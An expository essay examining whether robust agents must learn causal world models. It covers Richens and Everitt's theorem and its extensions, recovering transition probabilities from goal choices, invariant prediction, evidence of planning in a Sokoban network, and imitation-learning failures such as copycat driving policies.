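An agent in the first greenhouse might behave as if the vent controlled the lamp. While nobody intervenes, it guesses "open" every morning and is right 80% of the time, which is the best possible score. Then the gardener holds the lamp off and shuts the vent with probability 0.3. The agent acts as if the vent were open with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so it still guesses "open". The true probability is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The agent is therefore right 42% of the time instead of the possible 58%, and its regret rises from zero to 0.16.

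Shortcut policies also perform well in training and badly after a shift. Their success in training doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only robust competence and would lead us to expect the later failures.

The theorem fits the brake-light network well as long as the network only predicts the expert's braking, because a prediction doesn't affect the road. Disconnecting the brake light is a local intervention. If the network kept predicting well after this and all other local interventions, its responses would reveal that the light doesn't cause the braking. Moving the coin in CoinRun is also a local intervention, but the player's actions affect the game, so the no-mediation assumption fails and the 2024 theorem does not apply.

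Failure after a shift is only weak evidence that an agent lacks a causal model. A driver may understand how ice affects braking and still skid on ice they couldn't see. The contrapositive also doesn't specify which shift will harm performance or how likely it is to occur. That shift might occur on a shortcut policy's first day of use or never.

The theorem implies that if the training data are compatible with two causal graphs that call for different decisions after a shift, no learning method can guarantee good decisions in both cases. The greenhouse records, for example, fit both a lamp that affects the vent and a vent that affects the lamp. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions. Extra data can sometimes solve it. If the gardener starts shutting the vent and the lamp then comes on less often, the vent must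 affect the lamp, and a learner could discover this from records of the lamp alone. When extra data don't solve it, the learner needs a further assumption about how the data arose.

### How much robustness the theorem demands

No real controller copes with every local intervention. A binary variable has four, which are to leave it alone, reverse it, hold it at 0 or hold it at 1. Ten binary variables therefore have 4^10 combinations, just over a million. The theorem also requires low regret on mixtures of these, which can give the variables any joint distribution. A doctor who is robust in this sense would have to do well even if a random-number generator set patients' temperatures, provided the doctor knew this beforehand.

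Richens and Everitt acknowledge that they require robustness to a large set of shifts, and they expect agents robust to fewer shifts to reveal a less complete model. This seems right. An agent that copes only with changes to the lamp may reveal how the lamp affects the vent and little else. But this limitation considerably weakens the case against Brooks. He could say that his robot copes with the changes that actually happen in offices, and that this competence requires only a little causal information.

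The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed, and that this information reaches it from outside the causal graph. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, a forum post about the paper, objects that real agents have to find this out through their senses, which are part of the world. For example, a person who takes an umbrella after hearing that it is raining has learned about the rain through their ears.

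Richens and Everitt anticipated this objection in a footnote, and one of them repeated the answer in a comment on the post. Adapting to a shift is harder when the agent isn't told about it, because an agent that can adapt without being told can ignore the information when it is given. So an agent that isn't told about the shift needs at least the knowledge it would need if it were told.

The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show that any such agent exists. The greenhouse agent can't see the lamp or the vent, so if nobody tells it about the interventions, it can't detect them and has to make the same guess under all conditions. When the gardener holds the vent shut, an agent that always guesses "open" is never right, although a perfect score is possible. No uninformed agent meets a tight regret bound in this task, so the theorem is true of such agents only because there are none. The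 reply is stronger when the agent's observations reveal most of what has changed.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) covers the case where the agent must infer the shift itself. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem with many steps in which the agent sees only part of the current state. The paper treats shifts as interventions on a causal model. The agent keeps a joint probability distribution over its current state and the shift, and updates it as evidence arrives. The paper proves that, over a limited number of steps, the best achievable value keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on. Because the planner starts with a causal model, the result supports the claim that such a model is useful under unknown shifts, but not that an agent must have one.

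### When actions change the environment

The no-mediation assumption is the hardest one to reconcile with a claim about control. Richens and Everitt say that most control and reinforcement-learning tasks violate it, because the agent's action usually affects its utility by changing the environment. Their theorem covers an agent that guesses whether a vent is open, but not one that opens it. Their claim that there is no robust control without understanding therefore goes beyond what they proved in 2024, although they say the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs and they expect the result to extend. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, says the assumption restricts the result to "a very limited set of decision tasks".

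Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend this result in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model of their environment, even when their actions affect it. Their algorithm recovers causal knowledge from an agent that always chooses optimally. They also identify conditions under which an observer can learn enough from one robust agent to work out the best policies for all the other agents in the same environment.

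An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), illustrates mediation with a lawn sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass. The agent gets a reward for wet grass and a penalty for running the sprinkler. The task is mediated because running the sprinkler affects the reward by wetting the grass.

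The method from the greenhouse also works here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wet grass is worth 1 point, running the sprinkler subtracts 0.3, and either rain or the sprinkler is enough to wet the grass. Running the sprinkler then yields 0.7 for certain, while leaving it off yields the probability of rain, so the agent should run it whenever that probability is below 0.7. If the natural chance of rain in April is 0.4 and an experimenter makes it rain with probability q, the total chance is 0.4 + 0.6q. The agent stops using the sprinkler at q = 0.5, and an observer can calculate the natural chance from that as (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The observer can repeat this for other months to learn how the month affects rain.

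The observer in this example already knew what the sprinkler does to the grass. The workshop proof likewise assumes knowledge of which variables the agent's decision affects directly, and with what probabilities, and recovers only the rest of the graph. Knowledge of what one's own actions do is the core of a world model. An agent might well have that knowledge, but the workshop algorithm takes it as an input, so it cannot show that the agent's behaviour reveals it.

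Two further conditions are restrictive for ordinary control. The utility must depend directly on the action, and no action may be best for every fixed combination of the other variables that enter the utility. The sprinkler with the payoffs above breaks the second condition, because leaving it off is better by 0.3 whether the grass is held fixed as wet or as dry. The same problem arises for any action that lowers utility by a fixed amount and raises it only through its effects, such as heating a room or driving to work. The condition is probably stricter than necessary, since the observer could still learn the chance of rain from the sprinkler's behaviour. But the workshop proof, as it stands, doesn't cover this very common kind of control.

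These conditions come from the workshop version and may not all apply in the later paper, which Ceriscioli describes as refining the earlier results into a comprehensive framework. The workshop version also required optimal policies, and its extension to agents with some regret was still in progress.

For tasks with many steps, Ceriscioli and Mohan build a graph of two successive moments and recover the causal links within and between them. This graph is enough for the whole task if the rules of the environment stay the same over time, but it can mislead if they change. For example, on two days in the rainy season, a farm's irrigation system would seem to have no effect on the already soaked soil, even though it matters a great deal in the dry season.

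### Whether recovering a model shows understanding

Richens and Everitt discuss understanding because of systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately but hasn't improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. They worry that people will rely on controllers that nobody can explain. Their theorem offers a remedy, because people could in principle extract a readable causal model from any controller that is robust enough. Someone who read that model would gain some understanding, but it is less clear that the controller itself understood anything.

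According to *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, the term "world model" in the paper's title is misleading, because the theorem concerns only behaviour. The post compares the result with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms, an economist can describe the person as maximising a utility function. It doesn't follow that the person consults a utility function in their head before choosing.

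An engineer could write a table of the best guess for every setting of the greenhouse lamp and every value of q, to the nearest hundredth. An agent that only looked up its answers in this table would be almost perfectly robust, and an observer could recover the causal model from it to within a small error. But if the agent's task changed from guessing the state of the vent to opening it, the agent would have no means of using the table's information about the lamp, even though, by Theorem 3, that information is enough to find a good policy. Understanding normally includes being able to apply what one knows to a new problem.

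A defender of the theorem could reply that lookup tables are practical only for toy problems. With ten binary variables, the table needs more than a million entries, even without mixtures. A causal model in which each variable has at most two direct causes needs no more than 40 probabilities. An agent with limited memory that copes with all these interventions therefore probably stores something more like the causal model than the table. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on limits to memory and on how training works, and the theorem assumes nothing about either.

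The post also points out that the recovered model depends on which variables the observer chooses. One observer might ask an agent about sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness, and another might ask about dietary habits, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. They would recover different causal models from the same agent. According to the post, both models describe what the agent implicitly believes about causes, but neither is *the* agent's world model, since an agent that had one would presumably divide up the world in its own way.

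For an agent that makes mistakes, the phrase "implicit beliefs" fits better than "understanding". The agent that acted as if the vent controlled the lamp chose consistently, and an observer could recover a causal model from its choices, but the model would be false. Ceriscioli proposes studying such causal beliefs in suboptimal agents, partly for safety. For example, it could be useful to know which parts of its environment an agent considers safe to manipulate.

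Evidence about an agent's internal workings has to come from looking inside it. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed an internal representation of the board. When the experimenters altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions that couldn't have occurred in its training data. So the network was using the representation to make its predictions, which no lookup table does and which the theorem alone could not have established.

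## The view that the causal knowledge needed depends on the range of goals and conditions

On this view, causal knowledge comes in degrees, and an agent needs more of it as its goals and conditions become more varied. A Q-learner can therefore master one task without storing any transition probabilities, even though an agent that copes with every local intervention must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues argue that more varied goals require more causal knowledge within a single, unchanging environment.

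### What choices between goals reveal

Richens and colleagues build goals out of steps and call the number of steps the goal's depth. "Go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has a depth of two. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely the repair is to work and how likely the robot is to find an engineer, so its choice gives some information about those probabilities.

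They measure competence by a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best achievable chance is 50%, a failure rate of 0.04 means the agent must succeed at least 48% of the time.

The cleaning robot's sticking door shows how an observer can turn such choices into a probability. When the robot tries to leave the corridor, the door lets it through with probability 0.8. Suppose the observer doesn't know this and offers the robot a choice of two goals:

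- Move first, then get through the door on at most k of ten attempts.
- Clean first, then get through the door on more than k of ten attempts.

The first action only shows which goal the robot has chosen and doesn't count as an attempt. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.32, so a perfect robot cleans first. With k = 8, the chance of at most eight successes is 0.62, so it moves first. The observer sees the choice change at 8 and estimates the probability as (8 − 0.5)/10 = 0.75. More attempts would give a finer estimate.

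The robot needs to know about the door because it has to commit itself before trying to open it. If its only goal were to reach the kitchen eventually, it could keep trying until the door opened, and the feedback that Brooks relied on would be enough.

Theorem 1 extends this method to every transition in the environment. If p is a transition's true probability and p̂ is the recovered estimate, then:

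|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof allows for an imperfect agent, whose choice may change slightly too early or too late. Suppose it changes at k* successes out of m attempts. Given the agent's failure rate, the chance of at most k* successes and the chance of at least k* are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is about 0.49 when δ is 0.04. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability can lie far from an average, so k* can't be far from the average number of successes, mp. Dividing the difference between k* and mp by m gives the error in the estimate. Since each attempt takes two steps and the opening action takes one, m attempts need a goal of depth 2m + 1, which leads to the formula above.

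For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.04, the bound on the error at depth 2 is √(0.5/0.96), or about 0.72, which is useless because any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the truth. At depth 50 the bound is √(0.5/(49 × 0.96)), or about 0.10, so the agent's policy must contain a fairly good estimate. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error would be at most 0.05 if that rate held for all goals up to depth 2,001.

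Under this bound, a competent agent can be ignorant of rare events. If a transition has probability 0.01, the permitted error at depth 50 is about 0.02, so the agent need not have learned that the transition is possible. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the rules never change. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes worlds where a mistake can be permanent.

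### Agents with only immediate goals

An agent that only has to achieve goals at the next step needs much less knowledge. To be in the kitchen at the next step, the robot only has to know that moving is more likely to get it there than cleaning. It would make the same choice whether the door opened on 80% of attempts or 8%.

Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that even if an agent chooses optimally for every immediate goal, its policy puts no bounds on any transition probability. Their proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal in that world, so the agent's choices are compatible with it, and any given outcome there could have any probability from 0 to 1.

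Such an agent still has some causal knowledge, since it has to know which action is most likely to produce each outcome, but it doesn't need to know how likely the action is to produce it.

### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their recovery method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from a record of random actions, and the observer then offered it choices between goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities depended on both the length of the record and the depth of the goals:

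| Greatest goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped most with the best-trained agents, presumably because those agents had more accurate knowledge to recover. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error in the recovered knowledge still fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04.

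However, each of these agents planned with a model that it had estimated from its record, although the observer saw only its choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an imperfect agent that has one, but not that an agent built without a model will acquire one.

### Why new conditions demand more than new goals

An agent can reach every goal in its environment without knowing how the environment's variables affect one another. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within a single time step. To plan perfectly, an agent needs only the probability of each pair of values after each action. Those probabilities are almost always compatible with Y causing X instead.

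Suppose the greenhouse has a button that resets the lamp and the vent, and the agent can now see both. After 45% of presses the lamp is on and the vent is open, and after another 45% the lamp is off and the vent is shut. Each of the two mixed outcomes follows 5% of presses. This could be because the button turns the lamp on half the time and the lamp's heat usually opens the vent, or because the button opens the vent half the time and a switch on the vent usually turns on the lamp. The agent doesn't need to know which, because the four percentages are enough to plan for any goal, even an unusual one like an open vent with the lamp off.

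Now suppose someone unplugs the lamp. The agent has one chance to let in air, either by pressing the button or by pushing a stiff door that opens 30% of the time. If the lamp's heat opens the vent, the button will work only 10% of the time, so the agent should push the door. If the vent controls the lamp, the button will still work 50% of the time, so the agent should press it. The agent can't work out from the four percentages which is true.

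Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They suggest that there may be a hierarchy of capabilities, similar to Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Pearl's runs from what we observe, through what an intervention would do, to what would have happened if things had been different. They leave the details to future work, but the results so far suggest something like this:

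| What the agent can do | What it has to know |
|---|---|
| One task in an unchanging world | How valuable each action is in each state |
| Any immediate goal | Which action is most likely to achieve it |
| Any goal up to some depth | The probable results of its actions, more accurately at greater depths |
| Its task after any local intervention | How the environment's variables affect one another |

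The order of the last two rows is less certain than that of the others. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes no mediation, so an agent it covers could know how the lamp affects the vent without knowing what any button does. Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension partly closes this gap.

### Competence in parts of the world

Expecting an agent to be equally good at every goal is unrealistic. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that no single failure rate below 1 can hold for an imperfect agent across all goals if goals can be arbitrarily deep. Their proof covers deterministic, memoryless agents, which choose actions from only the present state and the goal. It uses goals that require the agent to repeat a task at which it falls short. If a robot's success rate for one delivery is 95% of the best achievable, its rate for 14 deliveries in a row is at most 0.95^14, or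 about 49%, of the best achievable. Its failure rate relative to the best achievable is then above one half, and a long enough run would exceed any higher rate below 1.

This makes Theorem 1 less powerful in practice, because its bound shrinks with depth only if the failure rate doesn't grow too quickly. If each extra step reduced the agent's relative success by 5%, the bound for a probability of 0.5 would never fall below about 0.27.

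Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In the case of the sticking door, they would ask the robot to choose between getting through exactly r times in n attempts and exactly r + 1 times, for each r from 0 to n − 1. With ten attempts, a perfect robot prefers 8 successes to 7 but also prefers 8 to 9, which shows that the probability lies between 8/11 and 9/11. The midpoint is about 0.77. An imperfect robot's choices give a wider range. If the true probability falls within that range, the transition passes, and the error in the estimate satisfies this bound, for failure rates below one half:

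|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and n = 50, the two terms are each about 0.011, so the bound is about 0.02. Theorem 1 gave 0.10 for the same numbers. But this comparison exaggerates the improvement. In the proof by Lu and colleagues, n is the number of attempts, and 50 attempts need a goal of depth 101. These are the bounds for goals of equal depth:

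| Attempts | Goal depth | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.161 | 0.060 |
| 24 | 49 | 0.104 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 101 | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 1,001 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 5,000 | 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.011 |

The remaining difference comes partly from the proofs. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the average and spread of the number of successes, so it allows for larger errors than a capable agent would make. Lu and colleagues instead use the exact probabilities of neighbouring counts. Their goals also require finer judgement, since 25 successes in 50 attempts are almost as likely as 26. But neighbouring counts become harder to tell apart as the number of attempts grows, so the second term of their bound never shrinks, and beyond about 2,100 attempts the older bound is tighter. Richens and colleagues also show that the error falls faster for capable agents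 with long goals, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

Lu and colleagues tried their method on agents that had learned from 4,000 random steps in a 20-state world. With a failure rate of 0.05 and n = 100, only 18% of the transitions they tested passed. In a 625-state maze, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door by a near-optimal route. When they instead placed a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. These agents, too, planned with explicit models.

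The results from an Atari-based environment are harder to reconcile with the theory. At the strictest setting, the average error rose from 0.028 to 0.053 as n increased from 10 to 100, although the theorem's bound at n = 100 is below 0.01. Lu and colleagues count these results as support for their main claims, but if the errors are for certified transitions, the results contradict the bound.

The method also requires the observer to know each transition's true probability, for instance from a simulator. It can therefore check what an agent knows about a familiar world, but the observer can't use it to learn how an unfamiliar world works. Lu and colleagues argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to show what an agent believes, because when an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is a false model of the world under which the same behaviour would count as competent. A robot that avoids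 a safe bridge, for example, may have learned that the bridge is dangerous, or may just be bad at planning.

### Robustness without the whole graph

The knowledge needed for robustness also depends on which conditions can change. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that a variable's relation to its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on other variables. A predictor that uses all the direct causes will therefore keep working after such interventions.

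Suppose rain in the hills raises a river, and a gauge measures the river's height. In invented units, the height equals the rainfall plus random noise, each with a variance of 1, and the gauge adds a small error with a variance of 0.1. Predicting the height from the gauge gives an average squared error of about 0.1, while predicting it from the rainfall gives an error of 1. If the gauge breaks and shows random readings with the same spread, the error of the gauge-based prediction rises to 3.9, worse than the 2.0 from always guessing the average height, while the error of the rainfall-based prediction stays at 1.

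The gauge, like the brake light, is an effect of the target and predicts it very well until something interferes. Someone who relies on the rainfall avoids this problem without knowing what causes rain or what else the gauge is connected to.

Peters and colleagues use this stability to search for causes. They take data from several environments, find every set of variables whose relation to the target is the same in every environment, and keep only the variables that all these sets share. The user can limit the probability of selecting a variable that isn't a direct cause. The method doesn't fit a causal graph or require knowing which variables changed between environments.

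The guarantee of stability does not cover interventions on the target itself, such as a new dam that changes how rainfall affects the river. Indirect causes may also be unreliable. If rain affects the river only by wetting the soil, draining the hills will change how rainfall relates to the river. The environments also have to differ in ways that expose unstable predictors. If the rainfall varied but the gauge always worked, rainfall and gauge together would form a stable set. The method would still discard the gauge, because rainfall alone is stable too, but a learner that chose the most accurate stable set would keep it.

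An imitator's target is the expert's action, so the result fits de Haan and colleagues' claim that a robust imitator should rely on the causes of that action. It also explains why the imitator can ignore the rest of the graph. The greenhouse agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem needed to know more because it couldn't see the lamp and had to cope with interventions on the vent itself.

### Models an observer can recover and models a network uses

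Theorem 1 shows that a competent agent's policy encodes a world model, but Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The greenhouse lookup table encodes a model but never uses it. Conversely, an agent may use an accurate model but plan so badly that an observer can't recover the model from its choices.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from 250 million steps of play, and its design includes no component for predicting the next state. Its memory is laid out like the board, and it runs its computation three times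 before each move.

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the 32 numbers that each layer of the network stores for each square. Some probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Others predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes trained only on the board, which suggests that the network had already computed much of what the agent would do.

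The evidence that the network evaluates plans is mostly a set of examples. In some, the decoded plan first took an obvious but blocked route and then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans also became better predictions of its later behaviour. This fits with the network evaluating and revising its plans, but a plan could also become more complete over time without the network comparing alternatives.

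The evidence that the plans affect behaviour is much stronger. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one. They edited its memory, adding the pattern for "never step here" along the short route and the pattern for a step onto the long one. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited. Random patterns of similar size had this effect in only 28% to 34% of cases. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. If the network stored these plans without using them, editing them would not have redirected the agent so reliably.

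Bush and colleagues found a forecast of the agent's own moves and their effects on the boxes. A full world model would also cover actions the agent does not intend to take. Theorem 1 can't establish that the agent has such a model, because the theorem assumes that every state remains reachable, and a box stuck in a corner stays there. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in one other game, Mini PacMan, and in a network of a different design. They say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

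Their findings also mean that the label "model-free" isn't enough to show that the policy lacks the relevant causal model, which is the second premise of the argument from shortcut policies.

### Whether the position can be tested

A critic could object that this view is unfalsifiable because its defenders can explain away any result. They can say that an agent that succeeds without a causal model had a narrow range of goals, and that one that fails after a shift needed more knowledge for the new conditions than it had. The claim that competent control requires a causal model would then be trivially true, because the required knowledge would be defined as whatever the agent needs to succeed.

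Defenders can reply that their claims are definite once someone has stated the range of goals and conditions. If an agent's failure rate is at most 0.04 for all goals up to depth 50, an observer can recover any transition probability of 0.5 to within about 0.10. If the agent has only immediate goals, the observer may be unable to recover anything. An observer also cannot attribute an accurate model to every agent. Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with representation theorems, which can be used to attribute beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random. Their method estimates the environment's real probabilities, so the estimates can be wrong, as they often were for agents trained on only 500 steps.

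This reply shows that the position has content, but an experiment could not refute the theorem. If an observer followed the method correctly and the errors exceeded the bound, that would only show that the agent or its environment didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Experiments could test the further claim that real agents acquire more causal knowledge as their goals become more varied. For example, researchers could train two model-free agents in the same world, one on immediate goals and the other on long ones, and compare the models recovered from each agent. They could also use certified transitions to predict which new tasks an agent will fail at, as the experiment with the key and the pen begins to do.

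The objection is harder to answer for agents outside the laboratory. Nobody can list all the goals up to depth 50 for a household robot, or work out the best achievable success rate for each. Unless someone specifies in advance which goals and conditions the robot should handle, its defenders can change the range after it fails.

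## Imitation learners that predict the expert well and act badly

Behavioural cloning has produced the best-known shortcut policies, but their success is mostly in predicting an expert's next action. This doesn't show that any of them also controls something well, as the first premise of the argument from shortcut policies requires.

### Why copying the last action scores so well

Suppose a recorded drive has 100 time steps. A pedestrian is in the road during steps 41 to 50, and the expert brakes in exactly those steps. One cloned policy repeats the previous action. On the recording, it is wrong at step 41, when the expert starts braking, and at step 51, when the expert stops braking, so it matches the expert in 98 steps. A second policy brakes whenever its camera image shows a pedestrian, but it misreads five frames, so it matches the expert in only 95.

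An engineer who compared the two policies in open loop would choose the first. But on the road, the previous action is the policy's own rather than the expert's. The first policy starts with the brake off and leaves it off for all 100 steps, including the ten when the pedestrian is in front of the car. Each frame the second policy misreads affects only one step, so if two of them fall in those ten steps, it still brakes in the other eight.

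Copying also makes accidental errors permanent. If a glitch caused the first policy to brake at step 5, it would keep braking until the end and differ from the expert on 86 steps.

Testing both policies on new recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because copying the previous action also matches about 98% of the expert's actions there. The expert changes action in only two steps out of 100, so those two have very little effect on an average over all the steps.

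### Adding the previous action

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues tested whether this happens to real learners. They used five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Experts trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations.

For each task, they trained the same network in two conditions. In the "confounded" condition, the input included the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. In the "original" condition, the Atari screens had no number, and random noise replaced the previous action in the other two tasks. When a confounded policy later acted for itself, the input included its own previous action instead of the expert's.

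All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's reward, while the confounded ones either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower validation loss than the original but earned less reward, so anyone choosing between them by prediction error would have chosen the worse player.

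De Haan and colleagues also checked whether statistics could identify the misleading variable in the MountainCar recordings, which was the previous action. It shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, while the two variables that caused that action shared 0.377 and 0.707. Controlling for the previous state and action didn't help, because all three figures then fell below 0.03 bits. The car's last state and action almost entirely determine its present state, so once they are known, even a real cause provides almost no further information about the expert's action. A standard causal discovery algorithm would wrongly conclude that none of the three variables was a cause.

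The experimenters added the misleading variable on purpose, so these experiments show that such a variable can do a lot of harm, but not how often ordinary inputs contain one. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Dequan Wang and others on two policies that drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both policies received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's recent path.

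| Input | Perplexity on held-out driving | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts the expert, so the policy with history was the better predictor, but it drove worse on all three other measures. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. That seems too strong for a single comparison in which the ranges for interventions and collisions overlap. The table also doesn't show that the policy with history was copying its past actions, since extra input can hurt in other ways.

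### Cars that stop and do not restart

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a failure that looks much more like copying. Their policy drove in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, using a single camera image, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the car's speed. It often stopped, for instance at a red light, and then failed to move off again.

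The inertia problem is an imitation policy's tendency to stay stopped once it has come to rest. If an expert waits at a light for 60 steps and pulls away on the 61st, a policy that never accelerates from rest matches 60 of the 61 actions. The policy can learn this without seeing its previous action, because a speed of zero predicts staying still equally well.

Codevilla and colleagues trained versions of the policy on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. With more data, a larger share of trips failed because the car stayed still, and the version trained on 10 hours drove best in most conditions. They explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours mainly add more of these and make the rare, informative moments a smaller share of the data.

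Removing the speed from the input wouldn't solve the problem, because a driver needs to know the car's speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input and also trained the network to estimate the speed from the image, so that it would learn to use visual signs of motion. This raised the success rate on empty streets in a new town and new weather from 66% to 90%, but some cars still failed to restart.

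They also compared two networks that differed only in their random seed. One tended to run into other vehicles, while the other crashed less but often stopped when nothing was in the way. The recordings were evidently compatible with quite different ways of driving, and which one a network learned depended on chance.

### Copycat policies

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave the failure its usual name, the copycat problem, in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expected it wherever an expert's actions change slowly and the imitator can work out the previous action from its input.

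The experiments used six simulated robots whose velocities were visible to the experts but hidden from the imitators. Each imitator received its two latest observations. Comparing two positions reveals how fast a joint is moving, which the imitator needs to know, but also what the expert has just done.

Wen and colleagues measured copying by training a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine. For Hopper, the average squared error was 0.0086 on the expert's actions but only 0.0011 on the imitator's. For a simulated humanoid, the figures were 0.693 and 0.018. The imitators were more predictable than the experts on all six robots, and the larger this gap, the less reward they tended to earn. One two-legged walker kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some imitators controlling Half-Cheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

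Predictable actions don't prove that copying caused these failures, since a robot that is stuck for some other reason is predictable too. Wen and colleagues obtained better evidence by discouraging the copying. During training, a second network tried to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and the policy was penalized when those features contained more information about the previous action than the next action does. On Hopper, this raised the policy's error in predicting the expert's next action from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but it also raised the policy's reward from 293 to 683, compared with 1,780 for the expert.

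The ordinary imitators did show some competence, however. In five of the six tasks, those with two observations earned more reward than those with one. On Half-Cheetah, the average rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. The improvement may come from the missing velocities that the second observation supplied, which a competent controller ought to use, rather than from copying the previous action. To show that the copying itself helped, an experiment would have to provide the previous action without the velocity.

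### Driving scores without looking at the road

Open-loop driving scores offer the most extreme example of prediction without control. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called Ego-MLP on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. The network received no camera images, only the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a driving command. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two complex systems that use cameras to detect other road users and map the road.

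Each system predicted the car's path for the next three seconds. The researchers measured how far that path was from the human driver's, and how often it would have hit another object or crossed the edge of the road.

| System | Average distance from the human's path (m) | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at the same speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
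| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |

The blind network, Ego-MLP, was about as good as the best systems on the two usual measures, distance from the human's path and collisions. One reason is that the car was driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. Li and colleagues introduced a third measure, how often the car leaves the road, which ranks the systems differently. UniAD with cameras alone was almost three times as far from the human's path as Ego-MLP, but it left the road about a third less often.

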